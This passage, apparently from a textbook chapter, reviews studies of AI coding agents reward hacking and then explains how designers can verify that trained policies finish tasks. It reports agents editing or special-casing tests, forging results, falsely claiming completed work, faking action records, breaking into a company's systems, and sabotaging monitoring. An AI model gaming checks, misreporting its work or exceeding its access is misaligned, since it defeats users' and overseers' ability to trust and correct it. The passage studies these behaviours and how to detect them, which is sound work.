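Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built programming tasks that an honest agent can never pass. They adapted two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programs) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects), by changing the tests to contradict the written description. They either altered one expected answer or added a test that conflicts with an existing one. The instructions told agents to follow the description, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut.

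OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54 per cent of those with conflicting tests. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered answer. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially.

Two changes made a large difference on the tasks with conflicting tests:

| Change | Benchmark | Model | Before | After |
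|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stop and explain if a test is wrong | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| | | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Option to end the task and ask for a human | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| | | o3 | 49% | 12% |

All the instructions that Zhong and colleagues compared on LiveCodeBench, including those with high cheating rates, told the agent not to modify the tests, so the prohibition alone was not enough. The successful changes gave the agent an honest way to end the task, much like letting the courier refuse an order. The option to ask for a human reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks relatively little, so agents did not just use it to avoid work. However, this option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

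Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped the agents from editing the tests, but they could still tailor their code to the tested cases. Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33 to 38 per cent.

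Instructions had much less effect in an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to speed up a program, sometimes with one of four sentences added to the task. Without an added sentence, o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs. The figure was 95 per cent when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended, 80 per cent with "Please do not cheat", and 70 per cent both with "Please do not reward hack" and when METR said that the result would help medical researchers. Rogero (2026) reproduces these results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*.

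METR ran each version only 20 times, so the difference between 80 and 70 per cent is two runs. The added sentences included no way to stop honestly, which may explain why they had so little effect compared with the strict instruction in *ImpossibleBench*, although the tasks also differed.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one set of software tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. METR suggests that the model may have cheated more on the second set because it could see the entire scoring program there. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" every time, so the cheating did not come from misunderstanding the task.

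Newer models still take shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1 per cent of runs by seven frontier agents. Reminding the agents that their results had to be valid lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and they often submitted work they had recognised as invalid. Rogero also reports a June 2026 analysis by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An auditing model examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro tasks and judged that the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63 per cent of the successful attempts.

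### Making the tests harder to exploit

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most common type of exploit, making up 31 per cent of the total, was skipping required work by forging intermediate results or signs of completion.

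One case closely resembles the empty report. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model, but the automatic checks only confirmed that a results file contained three numbers and that a model file existed. The agent passed them by making up plausible numbers and saving an empty model file. Thaman's grading program detected the exploit by recomputing the results on hidden data.

Thaman then improved the tag by restricting the agents' access to files, protecting the scoring program and checking each step explicitly. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent.

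A low exploit rate on easy tasks is not very reassuring, because every model's rate rose on harder versions with the same available shortcuts. The two Claude models went from 0 to 1.8 and 1.2 per cent. Neither increase would be significant alone, but the pattern across all 13 models was clear. We would expect this with discounting, because a longer honest route lowers the value of doing the work but not the value of the shortcut.

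Training can make the problem worse, because each successful shortcut earns reward. Thaman compared two models built on the same base and found exploit rates of 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, and 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

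In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to reward hack while training on coding tasks. According to Rogero, these models also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A more successful remedy, known as inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, so that learning to hack did not also teach it to disobey instructions. This method has gaps, and Anthropic's researchers recommend combining it with other measures.

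METR warns that penalising an agent for every shortcut a monitoring program detects also rewards it for shortcuts the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program, then fixing those. For a must-finish reward, this means correcting the tag each time someone finds a way to clear it without doing the task.

### Agents that report their own completion

Often there is no test suite and the user relies on the agent to report when a task is finished, so the agent has complete control over its own tag.

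In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents' reports of their work match what they did. They gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, collections of files to review. All the files fitted into the models' working memory. The researchers used the record of each agent's actions to work out which files it had opened, and they counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

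Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. The reports from these incomplete runs fell into three groups:

- 52.8 per cent explicitly claimed a complete review.
- 27.5 per cent did not mention the gap.
- 19.6 per cent admitted it.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had covered every file. These rates apply to demanding reviews of large collections with scattered evidence, which Smyth and colleagues chose partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims.

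In a further experiment, six of the models had to delegate parts of the review to other agents. More runs then covered every file, but the agents were no more honest about reviews that were still incomplete. Depending on the model, they failed to disclose this in 83 to 100 per cent of such cases.

One explanation from Smyth and colleagues is that training never separated doing the task from claiming to have done it. If a model always does the work it reports during training, it earns the same reward whether it has learned to finish the work or to report that it has finished. The difference appears only later, when the work becomes long or tedious but reporting it as finished still takes little effort.

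OpenAI has tried to correct this by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of incomplete runs, though nobody knows what the figure would have been without it. Smyth and colleagues also cite the system cards that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

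False reports are also common in everyday use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 per cent of them. They separately classified 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69.3 per cent overstated the agent's success. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database, but its new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. The user found out by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

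Comparing reports with records can catch many of these claims automatically. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector that checks each claim against the agent's earlier actions. On 419 reports, it scored 93 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The detector's underlying language model scored about 13 points lower when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims.

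Such a comparison depends on records the agent cannot alter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Smyth and colleagues, these agents expected the scoring program to inspect the record of their actions, and METR found clear evidence of faked actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 records.

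## Testing whether a trained policy finishes

A high return does not prove that a trained policy finishes its task, so the designer has to test the policy itself. If the designer has a complete model of the MDP, they can calculate whether the policy finishes. Otherwise, they can only observe a limited number of runs, each of finite length.

### Checking every state the policy can reach

Fixing the policy removes every choice from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state. A run of a finite chain almost surely ends up in a closed set, a group of states that it can never leave and in which it can get from any state to any other. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, note that the states a run visits infinitely often almost surely form such a set. The designer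 can therefore test the policy in three steps:

1. List every state the policy can reach from the start.
2. Split these states into strongly connected components and keep those that no transition leaves. These are the closed sets.
3. Check that each closed set contains a finished state or, for a repeated task, a marked transition. If there are several must-finish tags, each tag must be off somewhere in the set.

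If every closed set passes, the policy finishes almost surely. End components play the same role in an MDP, where the agent still has choices. If a task only has to be finished once, the designer should first change the model so that a run stays at the goal after reaching it. Otherwise a robot that delivers its parcel and then parks at the depot forever would fail the test.

Suppose a trained courier starts at a gate and takes a shortcut down an icy ramp. One time in twenty, it slides into a yard with no exit.

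| State | Next state under the policy |
|---|---|
| Gate | hall (0.95), yard (0.05) |
| Hall | customer's door, making a delivery |
| Customer's door | hall |
| Yard | yard |

The policy fails the test because its chain has two closed sets, and only one contains a delivery. That set consists of the hall and the door, where the robot delivers on every second step, and the other is the yard, where it never delivers. The robot reaches the hall with probability 0.95, so that is its chance of delivering forever. This failure is hard to see from the average reward. With a reward of 1 per delivery, the average is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 per step, about the same as for a robot that never fails and takes 2.1 steps per delivery.

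In a larger chain, the designer finds this chance by giving the value 1 to states in closed sets that pass and 0 to states in closed sets that fail. Every other state's value is the average of the next states' values, weighted by the probability of moving to each. These equations have exactly one solution.

Software can do all this for a trained neural network. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the tool COOL-MC builds the chain. The tool starts from the initial state, queries the network for an action in each state it reaches, and adds only the states that action can lead to. The chain may therefore be small enough to check even if the full MDP is not. COOL-MC then passes the chain to the model checker Storm, which calculates the probability for the whole chain, up to a small numerical error. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026)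 explain how to use Storm in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*.

This check can show that learning has failed even when the reward is right. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021, *Mungojerrie*) ran Q-learning with two automata that express the same requirement. After 2,000 episodes, one automaton reliably led to policies that succeeded with probability 1, while the other mostly led to policies that succeeded with probability 0.5.

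The result of checking a trained policy is only as reliable as the model used. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checks a treatment policy on a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy achieved the best possible chance of survival in that model, but it relied mainly on earlier doses rather than the patient's changing condition, so it may do worse on patients unlike those in the data.

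### Certificates for systems too large to list

If a system has infinitely many states, no program can list them all. The designer can instead look for a ranking supermartingale. This is a function V that gives every state a number of at least 0 and satisfies, for some fixed ε above 0,

V(s) ≥ E[V(s′)] + ε in every state s outside the goal,

where E[V(s′)] is the expected value of V after the policy's next step. If such a function exists, the policy reaches the goal almost surely from every state, as Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) explain in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*. Each step before arrival lowers V by at least ε on average, and V cannot fall below 0, so the expected number of steps is at most V(s)/ε. If the robot had any chance of never arriving, this number would be infinite.

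For the courier that always drives, we can set V to 5/3 in the hall and 0 at the customer's door. After a step from the hall, the expected value of V is 0.4 × 5/3 = 2/3, so V falls by exactly 1 on average. For a courier that takes the stairs, no V works, because the stuck state leads only to itself and V cannot fall there. The designer can leave out states that the policy never reaches, such as the stuck state when the courier always drives.

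*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target and stops within 1 unit of it. Each step moves the robot 0.01 units forward with probability 0.75 or 0.01 units back with probability 0.25, so its distance to the target falls by 0.005 units per step on average. The robot therefore arrives almost surely, and it takes an average of at most 10/0.005 = 2,000 steps.

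Now suppose a slope on the way makes slipping back more likely. If the chance of slipping at the steepest point is below 0.5, the distance still falls on average everywhere. If it is between 0.5 and 1, the distance rises on average on part of the slope and no longer works as a certificate, although the robot still almost surely arrives. It fails to arrive only if it always slips at the steepest point. A failed certificate therefore doesn't prove that the policy fails, because a different V might work.

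For a repeated task, the function has to fall on average in every unfinished state but may rise again after each finish. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, show how to obtain one from ordinary discounted returns. The agent receives 1 in each finished state and 0 elsewhere, and U(s) is the policy's expected return from s. The certificate is

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − U(s).

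W is valid if the policy almost surely keeps finishing and the expected wait for the next finish is bounded. In an unfinished state the reward is 0, so U(s) = γE[U(s′)]. If U(s) is positive, U therefore rises on average and W falls. In a dead end, U stays at 0, so W doesn't change and the check fails. Although this counting reward can lead a learner to choose the wrong policy, its values can still prove that a given policy succeeds.

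Abate and colleagues tested eight requirements on a 20 × 20 grid where a third of all moves went sideways. For each requirement, they compared a policy that met it almost surely with one that did not. The certificates were valid for all eight successful policies and for none of the others, whose chances of success ranged from 2 to 83 per cent. These tests used exact values, and a neural network's estimates would prove nothing until someone had checked the inequality in every reachable state.

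Checking the inequality also requires the transition probabilities. Akshay and colleagues prove that no number of samples fixed in advance is enough to find or check a certificate without further information, because the only way to the goal may be a transition too rare to have appeared in the samples. If the designer knows a lower bound on p_min, a program can estimate the model and use the model's expected number of steps to the goal as V. Let B be the largest value of V and η the total absolute error in the estimated probabilities. These errors change the expected next value by at most Bη, so V remains a certificate for the real system if η is below 1/B.

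This condition is stricter than necessary. It held in only four of seven benchmarks, but V was a valid certificate in all seven. In a 100-state example, B was about 10,667, so the theorem required a total error below 0.0001. The certificate was still valid with an error of 0.01.

A certificate may also stop being valid if the real robot slips more often than the simulated one. Giacobbe and colleagues propose a monitor that tracks the robot after deployment and places imaginary bets against the certificate. The monitor's wealth starts at 1 and grows when V falls by less than it should. For the robot on the hill, one possible stake multiplies the wealth by 0.9 after each forward step and by 1.3 after each slip. If the robot slips 25 per cent of the time, the average multiplier is exactly 1. The monitor raises an alarm if its wealth reaches 100. While the certificate holds, the chance of an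 alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the robot runs. If the robot slipped half the time, the alarm would typically come after about 60 steps.

### Sampling runs without a model

Without a model or a certificate, the designer has to rely on test runs. Suppose 300 independent runs all finish before the cut-off. If the policy had a 1 per cent chance of missing the cut-off on each run, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. The designer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

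When some runs fail, the designer can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. With no failures in 300 runs, the two-sided interval for the failure probability is 0 to 1.2 per cent. The usual textbook interval would have zero width here, as if the policy could never fail. Budde and colleagues also warn against adding runs until the interval is narrow enough, because the true confidence may then be lower than stated.

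Choosing the best of several policies causes a similar problem. If 20 saved versions of a policy each fail in 1 per cent of runs, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through 300 runs without a failure. The designer should test the chosen version again on new runs.

A run that reaches the cut-off without finishing may be slow or permanently stuck. Suppose that out of 300 runs, 240 deliver, 15 end in a fall and 45 reach the cut-off. Ignoring the 45 gives a success rate of 94 per cent, but the share of all 300 that would eventually deliver could be anywhere from 80 to 95 per cent. If the task is to keep delivering indefinitely, no finite run can prove success, because a robot whose motor always fails after 5,000 steps would pass every 1,000-step test.

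As in learning, a designer who knows a lower bound on p_min can identify stuck runs by counting visits to a group of states that the run has not left. A run may pass through several groups that look closed before it reaches one that is, so the method of Daca and colleagues requires more visits each time a new group appears.

### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

A deadline makes the requirement testable as well as learnable, even if the designer knows nothing about how the system works. But the test cannot distinguish a late delivery from one that never happens.

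Suppose each attempt to drive succeeds only one time in a hundred. A robot that keeps driving still delivers almost surely, but a short deadline makes the stairs look better:

| Deadline in steps | Keeps driving | Takes the stairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.900 |
| 230 | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.900 |
| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0.900 |

The designer should report the success rate at several deadlines. A rate that levels off below 1 suggests that some runs are permanently stuck, though it could still rise later if those runs have a small chance of escaping.

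A certificate can help a designer choose the deadline. If a task takes at most V(s)/ε steps on average, the chance that it takes more than c steps is at most V(s)/(εc). For the robot on the hill without the slope, at most 1 per cent of runs take more than 200,000 steps. The true share is far smaller, so a designer who can measure typical finishing times can set a much tighter deadline.

For repeated tasks, the deadline can apply to each round. For example, every parcel might have to arrive within 1,000 steps of its order. A single late parcel then violates the requirement. But a test covers only finitely many parcels, so it cannot prove that the robot will always meet the deadline.

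### Estimating progress from recorded episodes

Sometimes the designer has only recordings of a robot at work, each marked as a success or a time-out. In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) use such recordings to estimate how close a robot arm is to finishing. Each state has a value between −1, at the goal, and 1, for a state from which the robot will never finish. The update is

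V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ · min{l(s), V(s′)},

where l(s) is −1 at the goal and 1 elsewhere. A state k steps before success then has the value 1 − 2γ^k. For γ = 0.993, this is about 0.01 at 100 steps from the goal and 0.65 at 250 steps.

On its own, this update treats every time-out as a permanent failure. Wang and colleagues therefore first compute values from the successful episodes, then use those values in place of l(s) when processing all the recordings. If a robot times out after passing through a state from which it succeeded in another episode, that state and the ones before it get better values. With camera images, no two states are exactly alike, so a neural network has to generalise between similar ones.

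The tests covered two simulated tasks, placing a bowl on a plate and fitting a square nut onto a peg, and one real task, in which a person remotely controlled a robot arm to fold a cloth. The success score is the percentage of frames near the end of successful episodes for which the method correctly estimated that the robot would finish in the time it actually took. The time-out score is the percentage of frames in timed-out episodes for which the estimated time exceeded a standard limit of 100 or 200 steps. The Monte Carlo baseline learns from each episode's total reward.

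| Task | Score | Full method | Without the second stage | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | success | 98.0 | 84.0 | 70.1 |
| | time-out | 92.4 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| Square nut | success | 72.8 | 62.8 | 56.3 |
| | time-out | 89.1 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| Cloth | success | 64.3 | 30.4 | 20.0 |
| | time-out | 92.3 | 97.1 | 99.1 |

The full method was much better at recognising states from which the robot would finish, but it was also more likely to give a hopeless state a good value because that state resembled a successful one. The second stage helped most with the cloth, where the operator often made mistakes and recovered.

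A designer can use these values to find where an episode went wrong, such as the moment the bowl slipped from the gripper. The values don't prove that a policy finishes, and the scores don't measure how often it does, because Wang and colleagues chose equal numbers of successes and time-outs.

### A checklist for test runs

The designer should record three things separately for every test run: whether the task is done, whether the tag has cleared, and the return. For the courier, this means the following:

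- **Acceptance:** Count the parcels offered as well as those accepted.
- **Task:** Ask the customer or look for the parcel, both at the deadline and some time afterwards. Give the success rate with its confidence interval.
- **Cut-offs:** Report runs that reached the cut-off separately from runs in which the robot certainly failed.
- **Tag:** Count the runs in which the tag cleared but the parcel did not arrive. Even one means that the tag needs correcting.
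- **Reward:** Compare the returns of runs that delivered with those of runs that did not. If some failures earn as much as successes, correct the reward before training further.
- **Model:** If there is a model, look for closed sets without a delivery, and define a delivery by where the parcel is, not by the tag.
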